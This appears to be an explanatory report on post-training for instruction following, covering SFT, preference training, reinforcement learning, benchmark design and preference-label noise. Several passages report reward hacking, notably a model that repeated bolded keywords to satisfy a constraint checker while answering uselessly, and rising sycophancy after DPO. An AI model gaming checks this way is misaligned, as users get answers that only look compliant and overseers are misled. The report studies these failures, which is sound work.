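# Data curation versus architecture changes for instruction-following in language models

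## How language models are trained to follow instructions

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text and writes by picking one piece after another. Instruction following means doing what a prompt asks, including meeting its explicit constraints on length, format or content. Training on web text does not make a model reliable at this, so developers add the ability in further rounds of training called post-training. If the model still fails to follow instructions, they can try better training examples, a different internal design, a better signal for scoring answers, a different training algorithm, or a bigger model. These remedies act at different points in the training pipeline.

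Training treats a requirement differently depending on whether a short program can check it or it calls for judgement. The prompt "Summarize this report in exactly three bullets" includes both kinds. A program can count the bullets, but deciding whether the summary is good takes judgement.

### Pretraining

The developer first trains the model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives more probability to the token (a word or part of a word) that comes next in the text. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which continued "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name and then added calendar trivia and fragments of web metadata.

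Given the three-bullet prompt, a base model might well produce three bullets. It might also produce five, or a list of further exercises, since on the web such an instruction often appears in a worksheet beside similar ones. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes an example in which the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, returned three more writing assignments. The researchers chose the prompt to illustrate this behavior, but we should expect such behavior from next-token training.

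### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model to reproduce example responses to instructions. The developer puts each example into a chat template, a fixed layout in which special tokens mark where the system's instructions, the user's message and the assistant's reply begin. Training then proceeds much as before, except that, as Lambert explains, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) counts only the tokens of the response:

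$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the example response, $T$ is its length in tokens, $y_t$ is its $t$-th token, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to $y_t$ given $x$ and $y_{<t}$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset $D$. The loss falls as the model assigns higher probability to each token of the example response.

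The formula is the same whether the response is good or bad. If the example answer to the three-bullet prompt has four bullets, training raises the probability of the fourth bullet just as it does for the other three. Three bullets that miss the report's main finding also do damage, but the flaw is harder to notice.

Prompts also cause problems because they only partly convey what the user wants. Someone who types only "summarize this" may have wanted three bullets for a slide, and the person writing the example answer has to guess. Proofreading the answer can't recover what the prompt left out. Ouyang and colleagues told their labelers to infer the user's intent and to skip inputs where the task was very unclear, but they acknowledge that the labelers' reading could differ from what the user meant.

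These datasets have grown a great deal. OpenAI's 2022 work used about 13,000 SFT prompts, while *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists 2.1 million SFT examples for Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Of those, 136,833 belong to a set devoted to precise instruction following. At that scale, programs do most of the checking. It is less clear how much this checking matters. Lambert calls high-quality data key to performance, but also holds that a model can recover from some noise in its SFT data if later training stages follow.

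### Preference training

SFT trains the model on one response per prompt, with no example of a response to avoid. A preference pair includes one by giving two responses to the same prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. In the running example, the chosen response could be three accurate bullets and the rejected one a paragraph.

The older way to use such pairs is to train a reward model, a model that scores responses. It is usually a language model whose last layer now puts out a single number. The training rests on the Bradley-Terry model of choice, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

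$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

$y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and rejected responses, and the sign $\succ$ reads "is preferred to". $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the score that the reward model, with parameters $\phi$, gives to response $y$. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. The reward model's loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the dataset of pairs $D$:

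$$\mathcal{L}_{R}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the language model towards high-scoring responses. Pure score-chasing goes wrong, because the reward model is only an approximation. If it has picked up a bias towards length from its labels, the best-scoring "three bullets" may be three very long paragraphs with dots in front. The usual objective therefore carries a penalty for drifting away from the starting point:

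$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

$D$ supplies only prompts, and $y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ means that the model being trained generates the response. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's. $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference but leaves less room to increase reward.

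Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. The penalized objective has a known exact solution: the best model takes the reference probabilities, multiplies each by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward, and rescales so that everything sums to one. Solved for the reward, this reads

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

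where $\pi^*$ is that best model and $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute in practice. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so the term cancels. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the model in training leaves a score that needs no reward model:

$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

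The loss for direct preference optimization (DPO) puts this score where the reward model's score stood:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_c) - s_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

$D$ is again the dataset of pairs. The score $s_\theta$ compares how probable a response is under the current model with how probable it is under the reference model. Training raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's, and gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. This weighting is sensible when the labels are right, but if someone has swapped the labels on an easy pair, the pair looks like a bad mistake by the model and also gets a heavy weight.

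Preference data can have faults other than swapped labels. In the OpenAI project, the labelers who produced the training data agreed 72.6% of the time, and most comparisons were judged by only one contractor to save money. Two careful people can prefer different summaries, so with one label per pair, nobody can tell whether an unexpected label is a mistake or a reasonable difference in preference. Labelers and judge models also tend to favor the same features, among which Lambert lists long answers, certain formatting, a strong opening and agreement with the user.

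Many developers now build preference pairs without asking anyone to compare the responses. One method prompts a model twice, once with the constraint and once without, and labels the response to the constrained prompt as chosen. This suits the three-bullet case well, although the label is wrong whenever the unconstrained response has three bullets and the constrained one does not. Another method labels a larger model's response as chosen and a smaller model's as rejected. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 125,000 Olmo 3 pairs made this way, with chosen responses from a 32-billion-parameter model and rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The rate at which the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 sided with users' stated views more than doubled after the DPO stage, and training on these pairs alone raised it more than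 training on pairs that a GPT model had judged. This kind of fault need not be visible in any single pair, so someone checking labels one at a time could approve them all.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, something scores them, and the algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. The two algorithms most relevant here compare scores against different baselines. PPO (proximal policy optimization), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), compares each score with a second network's prediction and clips each update to remove the incentive for a large change. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), has no second network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and measures how far each score is from the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation.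 For example, if two of eight sampled summaries have exactly three bullets and earn 1, while the rest earn 0, the two scores of 1 become +1.7 and the six scores of 0 become −0.6.

The scores can come from a reward model, as in the penalized objective above, or from a program. A verifiable reward is one that a program computes by checking whether a response meets a constraint, which can be as simple as a set number of bullets. In a recent example described in *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the training prompts for this stage combined two sets of mathematics problems with instructions that carry checkable constraints. Verma (2026) writes in *What Broke & Why* that SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards teaches judgment against a program.

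A program makes no random errors, but it misses everything outside its check. A program that only counts will pass three bullets of nonsense or a summary of the wrong section, as long as the count is right. To cover the open-ended part of a request, some developers write a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge model scores one by one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this method depends strongly on the quality of the judge. If the judge favors length, it will reward longer responses at every training step, and the model will learn to write them.

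The order of stages has stayed fairly stable. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes pretraining, a further round on selected texts and another on longer texts, followed by SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Some 2026 recipes branch after SFT. In those that Lambert surveys, developers train separate specialist models for different domains, then train a single final model to match them (Kimi K3 draws on nine such specialists). More branches require more datasets and scorers, so the faults described above can enter in more places.

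### Five levers, and some borderline cases

Researchers divide this pipeline in different ways. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits preference learning into model, data, feedback and algorithm. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) varies the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts used for reinforcement learning. Neither scheme separates a model's architecture from its size, which is necessary for comparing data with architecture, so this report uses five levers instead.

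| Lever | What changes | Borderline case that belongs here |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The examples, pairs or prompts, and how they are laid out | New delimiter tokens |
| Architecture | The computation that turns tokens into probabilities | A new embedding rule |
| Reward signal | Whatever scores the responses | A larger reward model |
| Algorithm | The loss or the update rule | A loss that tolerates wrong labels |
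| Size | The number of parameters in the trained model | More layers of the same kind |

Delimiters are the case most open to dispute. Suppose a developer adds two tokens that mark where the pasted report begins and ends, so that the model does not treat a stray command inside the report as the user's. Each new token needs an embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network, so the model gains some parameters. But the model looks these embeddings up like any others, and every layer works as before, so adding the delimiters is a change to the data. If the developer instead adds a "this is pasted material" vector to the embedding of every token in the report, that changes the computation rather than the text, which makes it an architecture change. Both methods appear in work on the instruction hierarchy, the rule that some sources of instructions outrank others, and a study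 that compares them is comparing data with architecture even if it does not use those terms.

A robust loss limits the harm from mislabelled pairs. It serves the same purpose as data cleaning but leaves the pairs unchanged, so it counts as an algorithm change. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one, as Ivison and colleagues did, changes the scores but not the size of the model being trained. If the developer uses the same reward model to remove weak SFT examples before training, that is a data change.

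Swapping one base model for another usually changes the pretraining data as well as the architecture, and often the model's size.

### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI set the pattern for this pipeline in 2022 with InstructGPT, a family of models fine-tuned from GPT-3 at three sizes. About 40 contractors wrote example responses for SFT and ranked four to nine model outputs at a time for the reward model, which was trained on 33,000 prompts. The team then used PPO to train the SFT model on another 31,000 prompts. The contractors preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time.

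The preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3 is strong evidence for post-training, because both models had the same architecture and InstructGPT was preferred even when it was more than a hundred times smaller. A separate group of labelers, who had not produced the training labels, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Training the largest version with PPO took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. However, some of the gain could be achieved by prompting GPT-3 to follow instructions. When the researchers gave it a few worked examples before the instruction, the rate at which labelers preferred InstructGPT fell from 85% to 71%.

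These results do not isolate the effect of clean data. GPT-3 had no post-training, so the comparison changes the data, the reward signal and the algorithm together. A side experiment in the same work comes closer to comparing data alone. The researchers fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks phrased as instructions, using about a million examples from each. Labelers preferred the outputs to those of OpenAI's own SFT model only 29.8% of the time for FLAN and 26.8% for T0, although the SFT model had learned from only about 13,000 prompts. The data therefore made a large difference with architecture and size fixed. The public sets were not dirty, so the result supports choosing relevant data rather than cleaning it. They leaned towards classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked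 for, and the test prompts came from those customers. The SFT prompts, written mostly by labelers, covered a wider range of tasks, and the labelers based some of them on uses described by applicants for access to OpenAI's models.

InstructGPT also succeeded with noisy preference labels, given how often the labelers disagreed. It still did worse when a prompt carried several explicit constraints or asked for a summary in a set number of sentences, which is close to the three-bullet request. Cleaner labels might have helped with that. Testing this would have required training the same model twice with the same procedure, once on the labels as collected and once on a corrected set, which the researchers did not do.

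## How the comparisons are designed and scored

The design of a comparison and the way it is scored both limit what its results can show. Training the same model on raw and on corrected data isolates the effect of cleaning. The InstructGPT team did not run this test. To measure the effect of an architecture, researchers keep the data fixed and change the model. A grid combines the two designs by training every model on every dataset.

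### Changing one component

For decades, machine learning researchers mostly kept a shared dataset fixed and changed the model until the score went up. Andrew Ng, founder of the industrial vision company Landing AI, argued for the reverse in a March 2021 letter, *Data-Centric AI Development, Part 2*. He described an AI system as code plus data, counting the model as code, and said that for many practical applications teams would progress faster by improving the data, especially with fewer than 10,000 examples. *Data-centric AI* (2023), an overview of the field that formed around this idea, attributes most of the field's popularity to Ng's campaign.

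Ng's main example came from a steel plant that wanted to detect 39 kinds of defects in its sheets. According to *The Data-Centric AI Approach With Andrew Ng* (Ng, 2021), the plant's system was 76% accurate and the plant wanted 90%. A few teams spent months trying other architectures and hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that developers choose before training) without improving accuracy. One of Ng's engineers then worked on the data for about two weeks and raised accuracy above 90%. Part of the problem was a defect that appeared in only about 30 of roughly 10,000 images. Two labelers had drawn boxes around it in different but reasonable ways, and the inconsistency made the defect harder for the model to learn.

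Ng also argued from learning theory that if a fixed rule links inputs to labels, the error on new cases can shrink in proportion to $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of training examples. With noisy labels, it may shrink only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$. Going from 100 to 10,000 examples would then cut the error by a factor of 100 with clean labels and 10 with noisy ones.

The steel project is a weaker experiment than it sounds, partly because different people did the data work and the model work, with different tools. Landing AI's *LandingLens Deep-Learning Software Cracks Complex Steel Inspection Code* (2021), a promotional case study of what appears to be the same project, reports accuracy of 70% to 80% before and 93% after. It also describes the final model as new and says the team spent less than 10% of its time on model changes, so the code did change somewhat. Relabelling can also raise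 a score without improving the model if the test images get the more consistent labels too. Still, the example is decent evidence that months of work on a model can fail to fix a fault in the labels.

In *From Big Data to Good Data with Andrew Ng* (2021), Ng told teams to stop changing the code only after they had chosen reasonable hyperparameters, and he meant this advice more for commercial projects than for research. His argument mainly concerned small datasets, but he pointed out that a huge dataset contains many small ones, such as the rare queries in web search. The same is probably true of modern instruction datasets with millions of examples. Two million examples may include only a few dozen that ask for a summary in which every second sentence is a question, and a handful of bad answers could spoil that subset.

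### Crossing data with architecture

An experiment that varies one component measures that component's effect in one setting. Suppose a team has two architectures, old and new, and two versions of its training data, raw and clean. It trains a model for each of the four combinations and measures how often each model meets every constraint in a prompt. The scores in this table are invented.

| Invented scores (%) | Raw data | Clean data | Gain from cleaning |
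|---|---|---|---|
| Old architecture | 60 | 66 | +6 |
| New architecture | 64 | 78 | +14 |
| Gain from new architecture | +4 | +12 | |

The main effect of a lever is its average gain over the settings of the other lever. The interaction is the amount by which one lever's gain depends on the other:

$$\text{main effect of data} = \tfrac{1}{2}(6 + 14) = 10$$

$$\text{main effect of architecture} = \tfrac{1}{2}(4 + 12) = 8$$

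$$\text{interaction} = 14 - 6 = 8$$

(Some textbooks halve the interaction.) With an interaction this large, "cleaning is worth 10 points" is true of neither architecture.

A team that starts with the old architecture and raw data and changes one thing at a time will find that cleaning the data adds 6 points and the new architecture adds 4, so it will rank data first. Another team, whose data is already clean, will find that the new architecture adds 12 points, twice what cleaning added with the old one. Both teams have measured correctly. If the first team adds its two gains to predict the score for both changes combined, it will expect 70, which is 8 points too low.

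The ranking also depends on how wide a range of datasets and architectures the team tried. Suppose it adds a third dataset with half of the responses shuffled, and the old architecture scores 40 on it. The gap between the worst and best data for that architecture is now 26 points, so data looks far more important than before, although the clean dataset and both architectures are unchanged. The team could get the opposite ranking by including an architecture that can use only the last ten words of its input. A claim that data matters more than architecture is therefore always about the particular datasets and architectures compared. It is most useful when a developer might really choose between those options.

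Testing every combination of five factors with three options each takes 243 runs, while changing one factor at a time from a single baseline takes 11. *A Light in the Dark* (2022), a study of industrial image recognition, improved the model and the data separately, then combined the most promising changes, because testing every combination was impractical. This method can show whether the gains from two good changes add up, but it misses any change that helps only alongside another, because that change looks useless when tested alone and is dropped before the final round. Few studies of instruction following test combinations of data and architecture changes, and the grid by Patel and Han, which a later section covers, concerns pretraining.

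### What has to stay equal

**Compute.** A common estimate of the computing needed to train a transformer is six operations per parameter per token:

$$C_{\text{train}} \approx 6ND$$

A new architecture can change the compute needed per token, so two models trained on the same tokens may use different amounts of compute. If the new design needs 25% more compute per token, the same compute budget covers 20% fewer tokens. The comparison at equal tokens is more useful to a developer who is short of good data, and the comparison at equal compute is more useful to one who is short of processors.

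Reinforcement learning makes matched comparisons harder because the model writes its own training responses. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) controlled the data carefully by comparing DPO with GRPO on the same prompts and starting models, but GRPO generated 16 responses per prompt, while DPO trained on ready-made pairs. Claims about speed have a similar problem. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested GOLF, a method that uses written criticism of failed responses to produce better ones for training. GOLF matched its baseline's final score on one test in less than half the training steps. But it samples a group of responses to each prompt and then a group of refinements, so unless the baseline samples as many, the saving in compute is smaller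 than the saving in steps.

Filtering data can take more compute than training on it, because the model that scores the data is often much larger than the one that learns from it. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, and training it takes about six. For a million examples of 500 tokens each, scoring with a 70-billion-parameter reward model needs about $7 \times 10^{19}$ operations, while training an 8-billion-parameter model on all of them needs about $2.4 \times 10^{19}$. The scoring takes about three times as much compute as the training, even if the filter then discards most of the data. A developer can make up for this by training many models on the filtered set. Someone who trains only one may do better to use the compute for a larger model or a longer run. Human checking also costs money, which a count of operations doesn't include.

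A filter that removes bad examples also makes the dataset smaller. To separate these effects, researchers can compare the filtered dataset with a random subset of the same size. They also have to decide how long to train. With a fixed number of passes, the smaller dataset gives the model fewer updates, and with a fixed number of updates, the model sees each example more often. An unequal comparison can still be informative if the model with the advantage loses. In the InstructGPT work, for instance, the FLAN and T0 models had far more examples than the model that beat them.

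**Hyperparameters.** The best learning rate for one architecture may be poor for another. If researchers tune their new method with fifty trial runs but leave the baseline at its default settings, some of the measured gain comes from the tuning. The fairest rule is to give every cell of the grid the same tuning budget. Choosing when to stop training is also a form of tuning. Huang and colleagues applied the same rule to every method, reporting its best performance during training, but this tends to favor methods whose scores fluctuate.

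**Random seeds.** The seed determines things like the order of the examples and which responses the model happens to sample. Two runs that differ only in seed will usually score differently. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the score between seeds, and let the team train $n$ models in each cell of a two-by-two grid. The standard errors are then

$$\text{two cells compared: } s\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{n}}, \qquad \text{main effect: } s\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}}, \qquad \text{interaction: } s\sqrt{\tfrac{4}{n}}$$

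With $s = 1.5$ points and three seeds per cell, these standard errors come to 1.2, 0.9 and 1.7 points. The main effect is the most precise because it averages over all twelve runs. The interaction is the least precise, and an interaction smaller than about 3.5 points could easily be chance. This is a drawback because the main advantage of a grid over experiments on single components is that it can measure the interaction.

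### Scores from a program

The most widely cited test of instruction following is IFEval, released in 2023. It has 25 constraint templates, such as a maximum number of sentences, and a short Python function checks whether a response meets each one. The strict score applies the check to the response as written. The loose score also applies it after removing the first or last line and some formatting, so that an opening line like "Here is your summary:" doesn't cause an otherwise correct answer to fail.

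By 2025 many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some with only 2 billion parameters. Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that the models had learned IFEval's 25 constraint templates rather than how to follow instructions in general. The technical report for Nemotron-4 340B, for example, describes making synthetic instructions from IFEval's own list of constraints. To test this suspicion, Pyatkin's team built IFBench, which attaches 58 new constraints to 300 unreleased prompts from chatbot users. The constraints include a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions and a word of French at regular intervals. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other leading models that did well on IFEval scored below 50% on IFBench.

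Pyatkin and colleagues concluded that most models overfit to IFEval. They are probably right, but the gap between IFEval and IFBench scores doesn't measure overfitting alone, because they also designed IFBench's constraints to be challenging. Their breakdown suggests that difficulty matters. An 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model passed 45% of IFBench's counting constraints but only 7% of its word-manipulation constraints. All of these constraints were new, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the difference. A cleaner test would need new constraints that are no harder than the old ones.

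IFBench scores have since risen a lot, partly because developers can train on constraints of this kind, as a later section describes. Grok 4.3 now leads the *IFBench Benchmark* page of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. IFBench has 300 prompts, so a score near 83% has a standard error of about 2 points, and these models are effectively tied. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis dropped IFBench from its overall index because the benchmark no longer separated the strongest models well enough.

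Only a month earlier, Ai2 (2026), the institute behind IFBench, had written that the test was not saturated and reported large gaps between developers. The leading Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, compared with 75.9% for GPT-5.5, although Claude Opus 4.7 ranked near the top of the overall index. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis suggested that this is because most labs focus their training on coding and tool use, which rarely improves instruction following as a by-product. If he is right, an IFBench score depends heavily on what the developer chose to train for, and crediting a difference between two released models to architecture could easily be wrong.

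### Scores from a judge or a reward model

Many studies use another language model to judge qualities that a program can't check. In AlpacaEval, the judge compares each response with a reference response to the same prompt, and the score is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins. Judges tend to prefer longer answers, so AlpacaEval also has a length-controlled version, which uses a regression to estimate the win rate if both responses were equally long.

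Correcting for response length can change a win rate more than the training being tested does. Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using scores from a judge that followed a rubric. The raw win rate rose from 31.9% to 42.2%, but the length-controlled rate rose only from 31.8% to 36.1%, less than half as much. When they trained Qwen-3-8B the same way, length control increased the gain from 10 points to 16. Readers therefore need both figures, because they can't assume a fixed adjustment for length. Length control also doesn't correct a judge's other biases.

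Judges can be sensitive to order as well, and may prefer whichever response they read first. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) handles this by counting a verdict as a tie if it changes when the responses swap places. The researchers compared a corrected training method with plain constraint rewards on IFBench prompts. Theirs had 1,065 wins, 213 ties and 222 losses, and with half credit for ties the win rate was

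$$\frac{1065 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 213}{1500} = 78.1\%$$

The method would have won 71% of the time even if every tie had been counted as a loss, so inconsistent verdicts can't explain this result, though they could easily explain a win rate of 53%.

A cheaper option is to score every response with a reward model and average the scores. Only differences between these scores are meaningful, so an average of 4.2 can't be interpreted on its own. A gain of 0.5 on one reward model also isn't comparable with a gain of 0.5 on another.

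The greater danger is circularity, where a team uses the same reward model to remove bad preference pairs and to score the model trained on the rest. If the reward model gives long answers higher scores, the filter will keep pairs whose chosen response is long. The trained model will learn to write at length and its score will rise, so the team can't tell from the score whether the cleaning worked. Scoring with a second reward model helps only if it has different biases, and two reward models trained on the same preference data will probably share many. This risk is relevant to PrefCleanBench, a benchmark of methods for cleaning preference data discussed later.

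Huang and colleagues sensibly used a Qwen model as the judge during training and GPT-4o for the final scores. The separation wasn't complete, because some training rewards came from comparisons with reference answers that GPT-4o had written. A constraint checker or a new group of human raters, like the one in the InstructGPT work, would be more independent.

### Meeting the constraint and serving the user

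Pyatkin and colleagues give an extreme example of what a constraint checker can miss, from a model trained on constraint rewards. The prompt was a question about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, and it required an answer with at least 972 words, certain keywords and at least six highlighted sections. The model wrote the required keywords in bold repeatedly. It had learned to satisfy the checker, but its answer was useless for setting the price.

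In a more general test, GPT-4.1 was shown each prompt without its constraints and rated responses from before and after the constraint training. The trained model met more constraints, but its responses got lower ratings. This shows a real tension between meeting constraints and response quality, though probably not its full size or cause. A recipe that never repeats a word will read strangely to a judge that wasn't shown that constraint. Some of the drop may therefore come from obeying the user, and some from the kind of damage seen in the flower shop answer. Separating the two effects would require showing the judge the whole prompt and having it rate only the responses that met the constraint.

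A response can serve the user's purpose well but use four bullets when the prompt asked for three. A strict checker gives it zero, while a judge may barely lower its score. Removing miscounted examples from the training data could therefore raise an IFEval score without changing an AlpacaEval score, and removing dull or unhelpful answers could raise the AlpacaEval score without changing the IFEval score. Reporting only one of these scores can make one kind of cleaning look useless.

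### Rubrics and longer conversations

Several newer tests try to cover both kinds of requirement with rubrics of yes-or-no criteria. *AdvancedIF* (2025) has 1,645 prompts, and human experts wrote both the prompts and their criteria. Of these prompts, 736 are multi-turn and test whether a model still follows instructions from earlier in the conversation, while others test whether it obeys a system prompt. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) presents IFEval as a clear example of a test whose checks fall short of what it is meant to measure. It offers an alternative with 75 public prompts and a total of 1,559 criteria.

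With about 21 criteria per prompt, the way of adding them up changes the apparent size of an effect. Suppose cleaner data raises the pass rate on each criterion from 95% to 97%, and the criteria are independent. The average over criteria rises by 2 points. The share of responses that pass all 21 rises from 34% to 53%:

$$0.95^{21} \approx 0.34, \qquad 0.97^{21} \approx 0.53$$

The model has improved by the same amount in both cases. All-or-nothing scoring is closer to the experience of a user who needs every requirement met, but it makes the change to the data or architecture look much more effective, so it would be a mistake to compare gains across the two scales.

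Most program-checked tests have a single turn and one or two constraints. *ComplexIF* (2026) spreads several constraints across turns and scores only the final response, which must satisfy all of them. This is closer to ordinary use, in which someone asks for three bullets, then for simpler language, and expects three simple bullets. It also tests whether a model can keep track of a long conversation, so an architecture that handles long texts better might score higher here without improving on IFEval.

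Strong models still have room to improve on these harder tests. On the *Benchmarks* page of Surge AI, a company that sells training data, GPT-6 Astra leads ComplexConstraints with 70.8%. On HANDBOOK.md, where an agent has to follow a 100-page company handbook, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 52.3%.

Rubrics limit a judge's discretion, but the judge still decides whether each criterion is met. *RubricEval* (2026) tests judges on these decisions, using 20,685 criteria that people wrote or verified. Models can also overfit to rubrics, as they can to IFEval's templates. ComplexConstraints has a training set of 1,000 prompts, built through the same process as its test set but with no prompts in common. A model trained on it may learn what these particular experts like to ask for, as well as how to follow instructions. The researchers therefore also tested their models on two benchmarks written by other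 teams, AdvancedIF and MultiChallenge (273 conversations).

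## What theory says about wrong preference labels

Label noise means preference labels that disagree with the preference they are meant to record. The harm depends on the kind of noise as well as the amount. Random mistakes mostly slow learning, and more data can make up for them, but if the labels are consistently biased, the model learns something false and more data with the same bias reinforces it.

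### Kinds of noise

Suppose a user asks for a report in three bullets, and a labeler has to choose between three accurate bullets and a long paragraph. Clicking the wrong button produces a random flip, which could happen on any pair and in either direction. A labeler who tends to pick the longer answer has a systematic bias, so the errors all favor longer answers. Two labelers may also disagree without either being wrong.

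Both responses may also be bad, for instance because each invents a figure. The label can correctly identify the less bad one, but DPO and reward models use only the difference between the two scores, so neither can learn from the label that both responses are bad. Most of the theory covers only wrong labels, but *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) treats a noisy dataset as a mixture in which some examples have an unreliable label, a poor prompt or poor responses.

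Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, looked for these faults in Anthropic-HH, a widely used dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies. Three members of their lab relabelled 160 pairs, with "both are good" and "both are bad" as extra options. By majority vote, they preferred the response the dataset marked as rejected in 25% of the pairs and found both responses bad in another 25%. With so few pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The three agreed only moderately with each other, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.46 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

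The team then sorted the pairs with low agreement, and those with two bad responses, by the source of the problem:

| Source of unreliability | Low-agreement pairs | "Both are bad" pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler's mistake | 2% | 0% |
| Subjective question or missing context | 28% | 0% |
| Different criteria, such as a quick answer or a clarifying question | 29% | 25% |
| Different thresholds for the same criterion | 37% | 0% |
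| Harmful suggestions in both responses | 0% | 39% |
| Misinformation or irrelevance in both responses | 4% | 36% |

Subjectivity, criteria and thresholds account for 94% of the low-agreement pairs. Cleaning can't restore the correct label for these pairs, because there may not be one. Mistakes account for 2%, but this doesn't mean they are rare overall, since relabelers would usually agree about an obvious mistake and it would rarely appear among low-agreement pairs.

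Larger datasets also have high noise rates. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects published noise rates, counting a label as noisy if it disagrees with a reference such as an expert's preference. The rates were 19% to 37% for human labelers on one set of questions, 15% to 41% for AI judges and 21% to 37% for reward models.

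Such rates mix errors with real disagreement, and agreement figures alone can't separate the two. The InstructGPT labelers, for example, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair of responses had one right answer and each labeler independently missed it with probability $e$, two labelers would agree with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$, so 72.6% agreement would imply an error rate of about 16%. But the same agreement would arise without any errors if people's preferences split 84 to 16 on every pair.

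### Random flips

Let $p$ be the probability that a careful labeler prefers response A to response B. Suppose that each label then has the same chance $e$ of being swapped, whatever the pair. The recorded label favors A if the labeler preferred A and no swap occurred, or if the labeler preferred B and a swap did occur:

$$p_{\text{obs}} = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $e = 0.2$, the observed probability is $0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.68$. In the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between two responses is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so the apparent gap falls from 1.39 to 0.75. A model that fits the noisy labels perfectly would learn a reward gap just over half the true size.

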